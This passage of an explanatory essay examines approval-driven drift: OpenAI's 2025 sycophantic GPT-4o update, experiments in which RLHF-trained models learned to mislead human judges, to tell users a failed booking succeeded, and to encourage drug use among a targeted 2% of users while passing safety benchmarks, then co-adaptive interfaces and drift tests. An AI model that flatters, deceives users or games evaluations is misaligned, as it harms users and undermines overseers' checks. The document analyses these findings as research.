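In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained what had happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* on 29 April and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May.

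OpenAI trains its updates on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also saw cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened generally.

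The update went through OpenAI's usual checks before release.

| Check | What it covered | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | maths, coding, chat performance, personality | results generally good |
| A/B test with a small group of users | thumbs, side-by-side preferences, usage patterns | users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | how the model behaves in conversation | some testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
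| Sycophancy evaluation | none in the release process | no result |

Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on tests, although some testers worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI gave the positive numbers more weight than the testers' concerns, which it later called the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a weak check on this update because it measured the same thumbs ratings that the update had trained the model to earn. A model that had learned to please users without helping them would have passed. The testers' impressions were the closest thing to a reference measure, but they were informal, and OpenAI had no rule for weighing them.

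The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In the first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help with mistakes that users discover later, such as the formula that skips the last row. It would help less when a user is still happy months later to have been told they were right. In the second post, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an early test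 phase for volunteers and fuller notes on each update's known limitations. OpenAI made these commitments within days of the rollback, too early to report results in either post.

The episode looks like drift from intent, but OpenAI published no approval rates and no measure of how well the model served people. It called its account of the cause an "early assessment", and it did not report testing how much of the flattery disappeared when only the thumbs signal was removed. So although this is the best public example of approval training going wrong in a widely used product, it can't show how much of the problem users' ratings caused.

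### Approval without correctness

Controlled experiments can separate approval from success because the researchers know the right answers. Wen and colleagues trained models on two tasks. In one, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem. The researchers then paid 35 people to judge the arguments, at three minutes each, and 10 students to judge the programs, at ten minutes each. The judges could read the passage or run the program, and they earned more for correct verdicts.

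Training raised approval in all three set-ups but barely changed how often the models were right. People also accepted more wrong answers after training. Wen and colleagues measured this on questions that the model got wrong both before and after.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
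| Questions; people's judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions; people's general preferences between chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs; passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a pilot study for the programming task, people checked programs mostly by writing two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, its wrong programs often passed every test the judges wrote. They were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions, so the judges relied even more on tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% but failed the first test a judge tried.

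Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found serious problems with the question task. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the software cut them to fewer than 500. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model never received the passage at all. Under these conditions, the model could learn to sound correct but not to answer correctly. When they repeated the training, the model gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

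They then switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, gave it and the reward model the full passages, and made a few smaller changes. Accuracy rose during training from 49%, which is near chance, to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy fell back almost to chance, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, which suggests that the pattern was fragile.

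However, Chandna and colleagues corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the study with human judges. They accept the general claim that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people. The original study still shows that people accepted more wrong answers from models trained this way, but it covers a narrower situation than its title implies, in which the model lacks the information to answer correctly and the reward cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

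*Machine Bullshit* (2025) describes a simulated marketplace in which people made decisions after talking to an assistant, and estimates how much each misleading tactic harmed them. After RLHF, the most harmful tactic was *paltering*, which is misleading someone with true statements. Vague "weasel words" did less harm than before RLHF. A buyer can more easily discount a vague claim than a true one that leaves out a flaw.

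### Finding the two per cent

In the study by Wen and colleagues, the model had no information about the people judging its answers. Users of an assistant tell it about themselves, so training can teach it what pleases each kind of person. Williams and colleagues tested this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The model talked with users simulated by other language models, and these simulated users marked some of the conversations as good or bad. The researchers updated the model on these marks using KTO and repeated the cycle until the reward stopped rising.

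In one kind of conversation, the user wanted to book something, but the booking tool returned an error the user could not see. Users tended to give the model bad marks for mentioning the error. After training, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether they should travel at all. In another kind of conversation, users who felt tempted by drugs, theft or violence gave good marks for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. These changes appeared within a few rounds of training.

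Williams and colleagues then made most of the simulated users reward sound advice and only 2% reward encouragement. The model learned to encourage the 2% and gave everyone else appropriate replies. One might expect the other 98% to outvote them, but the average reward is

R = 0.98·R(others) + 0.02·R(susceptible)

If the model can tell the two groups apart, it can raise each term separately. The small weight on the second term may slow learning but does not change the best strategy. If encouraging drug use earns +1 from susceptible users and −1 from the others, encouraging everyone averages −0.96. Encouraging only the susceptible users and giving the others good advice earns the highest reward from both groups. In the experiment, the model told the groups apart using the users' background descriptions, even when these did not mention gullibility.

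The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Mixing in standard safety data, in some runs as much as three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on public safety tests. They also used a second language model to remove conversations it flagged as harmful from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the false reports of success, but the trained model instead learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after training, and showed none at all when 2% of users were susceptible. These tests contain few of the cues that trigger the behaviour.

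The main weakness of the study is that its users were simulated. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful advice, and they admit that one of the four kinds of conversation was unrealistic. The results show that a model trained this way will exploit such people if they exist and it can recognise them, but the study did not measure how many there are. Similar results with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters make it less likely that the effect was specific to one model, though these are all small models from 2024. The GPT-4o episode shows that approval training can affect a large deployed model, but OpenAI described flattery of users in general, not targeting of a few.

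Many later models still agree too readily. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) summarises 2025 tests in which Wang and colleagues claimed to believe a wrong answer when prompting models from seven families. The models agreed 63.7% of the time on average, with family rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. This doesn't prove that ratings caused the agreement. A good score wouldn't prove that a model was safe either, because the manipulative models trained by Williams and colleagues often scored normally on such tests.

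### Surer, but no closer to the truth

Batista and Griffiths studied how agreement affects the person receiving it, and describe sycophancy as a sampling problem. When someone with a hypothesis asks a chatbot for evidence, an unbiased chatbot would draw examples from the world regardless of what the person believes, but a sycophantic one draws examples that fit the hypothesis. The person then mistakes these examples for independent evidence.

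Suppose someone sees the numbers 2-4-6 and has to guess the rule behind them. The rule could be "even numbers that go up by two" or "any even numbers". If the numbers run from 2 to 20, the narrow rule allows 8 triples and the broad one allows 1,000. The broad rule is correct, but the person believes the narrow rule is four times as likely. A random example will almost certainly be something like 14-4-10, which rules out the narrow rule. A sycophantic chatbot, told that the person's guess is the narrow rule, might offer 8-10-12 instead. This triple is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one, so the odds for the narrow rule rise from 4 to 1 to 500 to 1, and the person becomes almost certain of the wrong rule.

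Batista and Griffiths prove that if people choose a hypothesis in proportion to how much they believe it, sycophantic examples do not change average belief. In this example, 80% of people would name the narrow rule and become nearly certain of it. The other 20% would name the broad rule and almost always receive examples that confirm it. Average belief in the narrow rule stays at 80%, but almost everyone becomes sure of their guess. This can happen even if no one is biased, as long as people don't know how the chatbot picks its examples.

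In a test of the idea, 557 people talked to GPT-5.1 for three rounds and tried to discover a rule about three numbers, which was that all must be even. In each round, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence out of 100.

| What the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers, whatever the guess | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Examples chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
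| Examples chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Examples chosen by GPT-5.1 without instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions did about as badly as those whose chatbot was told to confirm their guesses. A fifth group used a version told to praise their thinking, and 11.8% of them found the rule, so a flattering tone did not hold people back. The choice of examples seems to have mattered more. Contradicting examples also helped less than the theory might suggest, since the difference between the groups that saw contradicting and confirming examples (14.1% against 8.4%) was not statistically significant.

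The session took most people less than six minutes, and the stakes were low. The random group also lost the most participants before the final confidence rating. The experiment did not test why GPT-5.1 picked confirming examples. Batista and Griffiths suggest training on ratings as one possible cause, but the model may have treated a stated guess as a request to check it, or continued the conversation in the most consistent way.

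### What people absorb

If a model learns people's biases and people learn the model's, each can make the other more biased. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in which AI systems amplified people's biases and people who interacted with those systems became more biased in turn. The effect was significantly larger than in interactions between people, and participants often did not notice it. According to The Debrief, a news site, people were less influenced when they thought the judgements came from a person, which the researchers attributed to an expectation that AI is more accurate.

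Simple arithmetic shows when such a loop grows. Suppose a person's judgements are off by b, the AI learns from them and is off by a·b, and the person then moves a share s of the way towards the AI:

b(new) = b·(1 + s·(a − 1))

If the AI amplifies the bias by half (a = 1.5) and the person moves a fifth of the way toward the AI's level, the bias grows by 10% each round and is 2.6 times as large after ten rounds. If the AI halves the bias instead (a = 0.5), it shrinks to about a third of its original size after ten rounds. This fits Glickman's remark to The Debrief that accurate AI systems can improve people's judgements. The arithmetic assumes nothing else corrects the person, so real biases need not keep growing this way.

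Other studies found that sycophantic replies both change people and win their approval. According to Batista and Griffiths, Rathje and colleagues found that short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people more certain and more extreme in their attitudes. People also rated those replies as better and were more willing to use the chatbot again. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* summarises a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, in which sycophantic replies made people less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict, but increased their trust in the chatbot and their preference for it.

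A developer who trained on these people's ratings would get more of the same replies. Someone who wanted help making up with a friend would have lost something but might not think so afterwards, like Bob after he came to believe conspiracy theories.

### Theories of long conversations

These experiments lasted minutes or hours, while many people use the same assistant for months. Yao notes that research has mostly covered short tasks and isolated replies. Several papers propose frameworks for what happens over longer periods, but they rest on observation, analogy and simulation, not controlled tests on people.

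Yao distinguishes what a message says from what the assistant infers from its context. A programmer who writes "I've been working on this error for three hours" literally reports only a fact, but the assistant may infer a request for both sympathy and a fix. Each inference stays in the conversation and influences the next one. In Yao's account, the assistant at first needs frequent correction, then fits the user well. In the last stage, which Yao calls the critical regime, it relies so much on earlier exchanges that it treats a refusal as a reason to try another approach.

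Parts of this are plausible, since assistants use earlier messages and OpenAI saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. But Yao's main illustration, the midnight report, is invented. The only quantitative support is a simulation by Chandra and colleagues, in which even a perfectly rational user could come to believe something false. Yao also claims that drift can slow down but never reverse unless the conversation stops. This conflicts with Yao's statement that corrections before the critical regime can reduce drift, and nobody has measured either. Whether the system picks replies to keep the user talking depends on how a developer trains it, which Yao does not examine.

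Lopez-Lopez and colleagues expect people who talk to agreeable assistants to ask narrower questions, check less and act sooner, and expect these habits to spread to family and friends who don't use the assistant. They suggest simple countermeasures, such as asking for the strongest counterargument or treating the third rewording of a question as a sign to stop. Dohnány and colleagues propose a similar loop for mental health, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable person's biases reinforce each other's effect on harmful beliefs, but they did not test this in a trial.

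*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) gives the most precise numbers, all from 847 simulated workflows. In groups of AI agents that work together, the share of tasks completed falls from 87.3% to 50.6% once the agents' behaviour has drifted, and signs of drift appear after a median of 73 interactions. These results depend on what Rath built into the simulation. The measure of drift compares later behaviour with the first 20 interactions, so agents that found a better way of working would also score as drifting. Rath also describes a 46% decline in one group of measures as the fastest and a 45% decline in another as the most resilient, although the two are nearly equal. The results don't show how a person and an assistant change over a year.

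### What ratings get right

Despite these problems, ratings contain information about what people want. OpenAI described its thumbs signal as often useful and said a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Suppose that 30% of an assistant's replies are bad, and that users give a thumbs-up to 90% of the good replies and 40% of the bad ones, and a thumbs-down to the rest. A thumbs-down then raises the chance that a reply was bad from 30% to 72%, and a thumbs-up lowers it to 16%. If users' mistakes were random, averaging many ratings would largely cancel them out. The mistakes become a problem when they favour something the assistant can produce more of, such as confident arguments or agreement.

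In the corrected experiment by Chandna and colleagues, training against a reward model fitted to people's preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points on questions with known answers, which is good evidence for ratings. That reward model could consult the passage, whereas users in the booking conversations rewarded false reports because they could not see the error. Approval is therefore likely to be most reliable where people can soon check the result, as with a recipe or a piece of code they can run.

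People sometimes want an assistant to agree with them. Batista and Griffiths point out that in creative work, following the user's idea is often correct. Someone writing a comic poem about a heron, for example, doesn't need the assistant to question the choice of subject.

An assistant trained partly on approval may therefore serve most users well, particularly if other rewards limit the effect of approval, as they did at OpenAI before the April update. Its average rating would then be high, but it would be almost as high if the assistant harmed a small group who approved of the harm. Williams and colleagues chose the 2% figure for their experiment and did not estimate it from real users. For a service with 500 million weekly users, 2% would be ten million people.

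## What records of the loop cannot show

The company behind Rosa's wristband could log every gesture, action and cancellation. Over ten weeks, the log would show her cancelling less and less, just as it would if the band had improved. We know only from her friend's notes that she had given up cancelling. More data of the same kind would not help, because it would not show which learner caused a change, how the person's behaviour changed, or what the person wanted.

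### Who did the learning

Merel's inequality concerns how good a pair can get. To explain why a real pair has improved, Merel and colleagues list four possibilities:

1. The decoder does all the adapting, and the person doesn't learn on the timescale that matters.
2. The person learns to use a decoder that stays fixed.
3. Both change, but the pair ends up no better than if only one of them had learned.
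4. Both change, and together they do better than either would have done by learning alone.

Software records its own updates, so an engineer always knows whether the decoder changed. But the records cannot distinguish real collaboration from a case in which one learner would have been enough, because in both cases the person and the decoder change while the error falls. The cases differ only in what would have happened if only one of them had adapted, and a log of a single run does not contain that.

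Suppose again that a person's signals land 8 cm too far to the right, and that the person ends up correcting 3.2 cm and the decoder 4.8 cm. Perhaps either could have corrected all 8 cm alone, given more attempts. Or perhaps neither can shift by more than 5 cm, so either one alone would have left the cursor 3 cm off. The log would be identical in both cases, because neither reaches its limit when both learn.

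Even with those limits, a fixed decoder would have worked if someone had built a correction of at least 3 cm into it beforehand. That is Merel's argument for fixed decoders, but not everyone accepts it as decisive. *Co-adaptive learning over a countable space* (2016) models a person who has to learn to use an unknown algorithm, much as people learn which queries get good results from a search engine. It concludes that, under mild assumptions, learning together can beat learning with a fixed decoder. The conclusions presumably differ because Merel's inequality assumes that the person learns the decoder completely and that the designer can find the best one in advance. Collaboration therefore remains possible in theory, but showing it in practice requires a comparison with people in loops where only one side learned.

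Speech implants may also improve because of their language model. Khajehnejad and colleagues want evaluations to separate the user's gains from the model's, and neural evidence from the language model's contribution. Engineers can partly do this by replaying stored recordings through an old and a new language model. But the recordings come from someone who had adapted to the old one, so the replay leaves out what that person would have done differently with the new one.

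### Estimating the person's half

Waggoner (2026) argues in *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* that estimating the encoder throughout a session does not, in general, show how the user adapts. Madduri tried to track users' learning this way with the forearm cursor. She cut each trial into 20-second windows in which the decoder stayed constant, and fitted one encoder to each.

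Let x be the muscle signal, as before, and let z be the state of the task. In Madduri's experiment z has eight numbers: the target's position, the target's velocity, the position error and the velocity error, each measured horizontally and vertically. The estimated encoder Ê for a window is the E that minimises

Σ ‖x − E·z‖²

where the sum runs over the window's 1,200 samples. Waggoner's theorem states that two people who adapt in different ways can produce exactly the same series of estimates. The proof constructs such a pair:

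1. The first person never changes. At every moment x = E\*·z, with E\* fixed, so the estimate is E\* in every window.
2. The second person does change. At every moment x = (E\* + Δ)·z, where Δ can differ from one moment to the next.
3. Choose Δ so that in every window Σ x·zᵀ = E\*·Σ z·zᵀ, where zᵀ is z written as a row.
4. The regression uses the data only through these two sums, so it gives E\* for the second person too.

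The proof depends on whether a suitable Δ exists. Putting the second person's rule into the condition in step 3 and cancelling the common part leaves

Σ Δ·z·zᵀ = 0

Suppose the second person's rule differs from the first person's but stays constant throughout a window. Then Δ can be taken outside the sum, giving Δ·S = 0, where S = Σ z·zᵀ is an 8 × 8 matrix. If the task varies in every direction, so that no weighted sum of the eight numbers in z stays at zero throughout the window, S has an inverse and Δ = 0. The two people then have the same rule, and the construction fails.

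Waggoner lists finite samples as one case in which a suitable Δ exists, but a finite sample is not enough if the rule is constant within the window. Eight sufficiently different samples would then force Δ to be zero, and Madduri had 1,200. The construction works only if the rule changes within the window or the task varies too little to produce eight such samples.

A regression over a 20-second window can hide a change that happens within it. Suppose one person always pushes with a strength of 2 for each centimetre of error, while another pushes with a strength of 3 for the first ten seconds and 1 for the next ten. If the squared errors add up to the same total in both halves, the regression gives 2 for both people. Fitting the halves separately would give 3 and 1 for the second person, so the recording contains the difference but the 20-second estimate averages it away. Shorter windows would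 catch faster changes, but windows that are too short hold too few samples to average out the noise in muscle activity.

Too little variation is a different problem, and shorter windows make it worse. If the cursor followed the target with a steady lag of a third of a second, the position error would always be about a third of the target's velocity. No regression could then separate the volunteer's reaction to the error from their reaction to the target's movement. Madduri separates these two reactions and uses them to judge how well each encoder matches its decoder. Her target moved unpredictably, so a perfectly steady lag is unlikely, but a nearly steady one would still make the separation uncertain.

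### What remains of the criticism

Madduri interprets a changing estimate as a sign that the volunteer changed. An estimate that changed while the person stayed the same would undermine this interpretation. The proof does not cover that case, because its unchanging person has the same estimate in every window, however much the decoder moves. Waggoner raises the possibility outside the proof, noting that a new decoder changes the states a person encounters, which can change the estimate even if the person's rule is fixed.

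This can happen if the rule isn't a straight line. Suppose a volunteer pushes in proportion to the error up to 4 cm, and no harder beyond that. Early in a trial the errors are 4 and 8 cm, the pushes are 4 and 4, and the regression gives

(4×4 + 4×8)/(4² + 8²) = 0.6

Later, with a better decoder, the errors are 2 and 4 cm, the pushes are 2 and 4, and the regression gives 1. The estimated encoder has risen by two thirds, but the volunteer's rule has not changed.

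Madduri's data do not rule this out. A single encoder fitted to 60 seconds of data matched the recordings less well than one fitted to 20 seconds, as it would if volunteers were learning or if their rule was curved. Encoders also changed more between the start and end of a trial than between neighbouring windows. Random estimation error would not move them steadily in one direction, but a curved rule combined with shrinking errors could.

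The volunteers' improvement between blocks and the changes in muscle activity at each electrode are better evidence that they learned, since neither depends on the regression. During trials, the direction of movement that produced the strongest activity at each electrode shifted. If a volunteer had only pushed less hard as the errors shrank, activity would probably have weakened in every direction.

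Waggoner accepts that the experiment shows how decoder settings affect the pair. Madduri chose those settings herself, so differences between conditions have a known cause. The criticism applies to conclusions about the volunteer alone, such as what they were minimising or how they updated their strategy. A fixed rule in changing conditions, a delayed response or a different penalty on effort could each produce the same estimates. In an article from UW ECE, the University of Washington's electrical and computer engineering department, Orsborn presents the framework as a design tool for engineers who expect both the user and the interface to learn. A designer who wants accurate tracking can work with predictions about the pair, but a therapist who wants a patient to use a particular muscle needs to know what the patient is doing.

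Waggoner regards the problem as a limit of this experiment, not of the framework, and suggests three remedies: adding small random changes to the decoder, modelling the user's hidden state under explicit constraints, and running longer experiments with fewer decoder restarts. But Madduri relies on the restarts to attribute the improvement between blocks to the volunteers, so having fewer would weaken that inference. Madduri and her co-authors do not seem to have published a reply.

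### Inferring goals from behaviour

Suppose an engineer overcame both problems and knew exactly how Rosa would respond in any situation. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even this would not reveal what she wants. Their argument has four premises:

1. A person has a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every state of the world. The observer knows the policy perfectly, and also knows how the world responds to each action.
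2. The person has a *reward function*, which gives every action in every state a number from −1 to 1.
3. A *planner* turns the reward function into the policy. It contains all the person's skill, habits, biases and mistakes.
4. The observer assumes nothing about the planner in advance.

Any reward function fits the observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the observed policy. Collecting more data cannot help, because this is true even when the observer can predict everything the person does.

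Suppose Rosa makes a gesture, the band dims the lamp, and she doesn't cancel. At least five pairs of goal and decision process would produce this sequence.

| What Rosa wants | How she decides |
|---|---|
| The lamp dimmed | She cancels anything she doesn't want |
| The blinds lowered | She cancels only if that is less trouble than lowering them by hand |
| The blinds lowered | She no longer looks at what the band does |
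| Nothing in particular | She follows a habit |
| The lamp bright | She reliably does the opposite of what would serve her |

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a goal and planner together. Any such program must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour. Combining that behaviour with an empty goal adds almost no length, so the resulting pair is among the simplest. Reversing both the goal and the planner adds little more than two minus signs, so simplicity cannot distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. These results hold for any reasonable programming language, although someone could design a strange one in which the right answer is shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that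 the true pair is more complex than the pairs with empty goals, because it has to describe human biases in detail.

### How far common sense helps

People guess each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone, which they call *normative assumptions*. Nobody seriously believes that Rosa does the opposite of what she wants, so we can rule out the last row of the table. The recalibration results showed that the assumption that people push towards their target works well in cursor studies.

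Researchers also model imperfect behaviour formally, often by assuming that people are *noisily rational*, meaning that they choose better actions more often but sometimes make mistakes. MIT News describes a method that attributes poor decisions to limits on a person's computation, such as how long they have to think, and can use those limits to predict later chess moves. Chess is a favourable case because a player's goal is rarely in doubt.

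Armstrong and Mindermann point out that noisy rationality treats mistakes as random, so it fails when people repeat the same poor action. Adapting to a system tends to produce this kind of repetition. The middle rows of the table describe ordinary people who are busy, tired or no longer paying attention, so we cannot use common sense to choose between those rows.

The friend's notes show how an assumption can go out of date. If Rosa cancels only wrong commands, she cancelled 20 of the 22 wrong ones in week 1 and let 2 pass. An uncancelled command was therefore eleven times as likely if she wanted it as if she didn't. Three uncancelled uses of the same gesture, treated as independent evidence, would favour "she wants this" by 1,331 to 1. By week 10 she was letting 30 of 38 wrong commands pass, and the same three uses would favour it by only about 2 to 1. Software that still relied on her week-1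 habits would treat this weak evidence as near certainty. It would also estimate from her 8 cancellations that about 9 commands in 100 were wrong, when 38 were.

The software could correct its assumption if it knew which uncancelled commands were wrong, but it lacks that information. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates people when it overrides their preferences by pushing them into situations where they act badly by their own standards. This definition would cover a manufacturer that moved the cancel control somewhere awkward, but it has the same difficulty, because to apply it someone must already know the person's standards.

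### What has to come from outside

Different gaps in the records call for different outside information. To find out whether the person, the decoder or both learned, researchers have to intervene, for example by freezing the decoder for some people and not for others. To estimate how the person responds, they need variation that is independent of what the person is doing, such as Waggoner's random changes to the decoder. An adaptive decoder's updates don't provide this because they depend on what the person does.

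However, interventions alone cannot reveal what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows how the person behaves in every state, including any that an experimenter might create. If the company made cancelling effortless and Rosa began to cancel more, most people would reasonably conclude that she had been putting up with errors. But that conclusion assumes that she cancels what she doesn't want.

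An experimenter can avoid having to infer the goal by assigning it, as in the cursor studies. Otherwise, someone has to ask people what they want. Their answers are also behaviour, so trusting them means assuming that people know what they want and say so. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. But this assumption is easier to defend than one about cancelling. Rosa has no reason to adjust her answers to suit the band if it never trains on them, and if her friend asks before each command, she can't yet have talked herself into liking the result.

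## Tests that detect drift

A log of the loop cannot show what the person wanted, so a test for drift from intent needs something the loop did not produce, such as a goal set in advance, an old copy of the decoder, someone outside the loop, a deliberate mistake, or the person's opinion a month later. Alarms on the recorded signals are easier to run because they need none of these, but they mostly detect sensor drift.

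### Alarms on the signals

Pun, Khoshnevis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings*, describe an alarm for brain implants called MINDFUL, which works in four steps:

1. Soon after fitting the decoder, collect a reference sample from moments when the cursor was heading within 4° of the target.
2. Reduce each 20-millisecond reading to nine numbers. Five summarise the brain activity, and the other four are the cursor velocity that the decoder produced then and 20 milliseconds earlier.
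3. Calculate how far the distribution of the latest 60 seconds lies from the reference.
4. Move the window forward by a second and repeat.

The distance is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate. Let μ₁ be the average of the reference readings and Σ₁ their covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. Let μ₂ and Σ₂ be the same for the latest minute, and n the count of numbers, here nine. Then

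distance = ½·[ tr(Σ₂⁻¹Σ₁) + (μ₂ − μ₁)ᵀΣ₂⁻¹(μ₂ − μ₁) − n + ln(det Σ₂ / det Σ₁) ]

With one number instead of nine, moving the average by one standard deviation gives a distance of 0.5. Doubling the standard deviation gives 0.32.

Pun and colleagues tested the method on recordings from T11 and T5, who moved a cursor to known targets with fixed decoders. T11's cursor direction was off by about 27° on average in the first three months and by 88° in later sessions, about as bad as moving at random. The distance had a correlation with this error of 0.93 over 142 days for T11 and 0.72 over 28 days for T5. Wilson and colleagues found that T5's signals change enough over such a period to ruin a decoder. The calculation uses the targets only to choose the reference moments. For T11, 16 minutes of ordinary computer use on the first day also worked as a reference, so the targets weren't needed.

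The distances reached about 2.75 for T11 and 0.9 for T5, so each user needs a separate alarm threshold. Users who push against a cursor that pulls to one side also change their brain activity, which may make the drift look larger than it is. Nobody has tested the method with a decoder that keeps adapting, which could follow the changing signals and keep the cursor accurate while the alarm went off.

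The method can also miss drift because it compares only how often each pattern occurs. If the patterns for "left" and "right" swapped places and the person used both equally often, the distance would be zero even though every movement went the wrong way. In practice, the distance grew as the direction tuning of T11's and T5's channels changed, so a perfect swap is an extreme case. Rosa's drift is more likely to go unnoticed, because she makes the same gestures as before and only the band's response has changed. Comparing the band's responses too would reveal a change, but those responses would also change if she had come to like a dim lamp.

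A distance or an error count still has to trigger an alarm at some point, and a slow change can stay within the normal daily variation for weeks. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up small excesses until they become noticeable. Suppose Rosa gives 100 commands a day and normally cancels 20, with chance moving the count by about 4. If c is today's count, the running sum is

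S(new) = max(0, S(old) + c − 20 − 2)

The 2 is an allowance that stops ordinary variation from accumulating. The alarm goes off when S passes 16, which would happen by chance alone about once a year.

| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellations | 21 | 18 | 25 | 24 | 27 | 23 | 26 | 28 |
| Running sum S | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 15 | 21 |

The alarm goes off on day 8. A rule that required a single day to exceed normal by three times the usual variation would need 32 cancellations and would not have gone off. CUSUM therefore suits sensor drift, when Rosa cancels more and more. When the band drifts from her intent, her cancellations fall from 20 to 8 and S stays at zero, so no alarm goes off. A second chart could detect falls, but cancellations also fall when the band gets better.

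### Sessions with known targets

In a check session, the person pursues assigned goals with the current decoder, so success can be measured directly. The software does not train on the results. The sessions should be equally difficult but not identical, because people learn a repeated test. *Federated Learning in Offline and Online EMG Decoding* (Malcolm, Uribe and Yamagami, 2025) used Madduri's forearm cursor task, where the target's path combines two smooth waves in each direction. The waves started at random points in each trial so that nobody could memorise the path.

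Their study also shows why the person has to take part live. They wanted to train decoders by federated learning, in which each user's device trains on its own recordings and shares only changes to the model. In simulations on Madduri's stored recordings, this appeared to improve both performance and privacy. With live users, the privacy advantage remained, but there were performance problems that had not occurred in the simulations. The live study had only one participant at a time, so each new model replaced the shared one instead of being averaged with other users' models. The stored recordings also came from people responding to a different decoder.

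Small check sessions miss slow drift. Rosa's success rate falls from 78% in week 1 to 74% in week 4, but with 100 commands per session, the difference between two sessions varies by about 6 points by chance. Her friend would need about 900 commands per session to reduce that variation to 2 points, half the size of the fall. By week 10 success is down to 62%, and 100 commands per session are just about enough to detect the drop.

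A test with assigned goals cannot detect that someone has stopped asking for things, as Tomas stopped telling his family stories. The tester can reduce this problem by having the person name the goals, as Rosa's friend does, and by reusing some goals from the first session.

### Bringing back the old system

To find out how much people contributed to a rise in success, a researcher can test them again with the original system. The researcher saves a copy at the start, lets both sides adapt, and then randomly gives people the old or the new version without telling them which. If people do better with the old version than they did at the start, the gain must come from them, provided the task has not become easier.

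*Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback* (Suhr and Artzi, 2022) describes a game in which a person and a software agent collect matching sets of cards in a 3D world. The person typed instructions and, as the agent carried them out, pressed buttons to rate its actions as good or bad. The researchers retrained the agent on this feedback after each of eleven rounds. Paid workers judged whether it had followed a sample of instructions correctly, and its accuracy rose from 66.7% to 82.1% over 3,368 games. The researchers then deployed the first and last agents side by side for another 571 games.

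| | First agent | Last agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users at the start | 66.7% | not tested |
| Users at the end | 70.4% | 83.6% |

Experienced users did 3.7 points better with the first agent than users did at the start. With experienced users, the last agent did 13.2 points better than the first. Suhr and Artzi attribute roughly 20% of the improvement to users adapting. That share is uncertain because each agent's result in the final comparison is based on only 400 judged instructions. Chance could explain the 3.7-point gain, but hardly the 13.2-point one.

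The users' approval also rose, with positive feedback increasing from 44.9% to 60.3% of the agent's actions. The proxy and the reference measure rose together, so there is no sign of drift from intent, but the judges compared the agent's actions with the written instruction and could not see what the user had hoped for. Users also gave fewer instructions that named several cards, with the share falling from 6.5% to 3.7%. Those instructions were harder to carry out, so this change would raise accuracy by itself. The game score, which rose from 3.3 to 5.3 points, is a useful second check because timid instructions would lead to fewer collected sets.

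### Swapping partners

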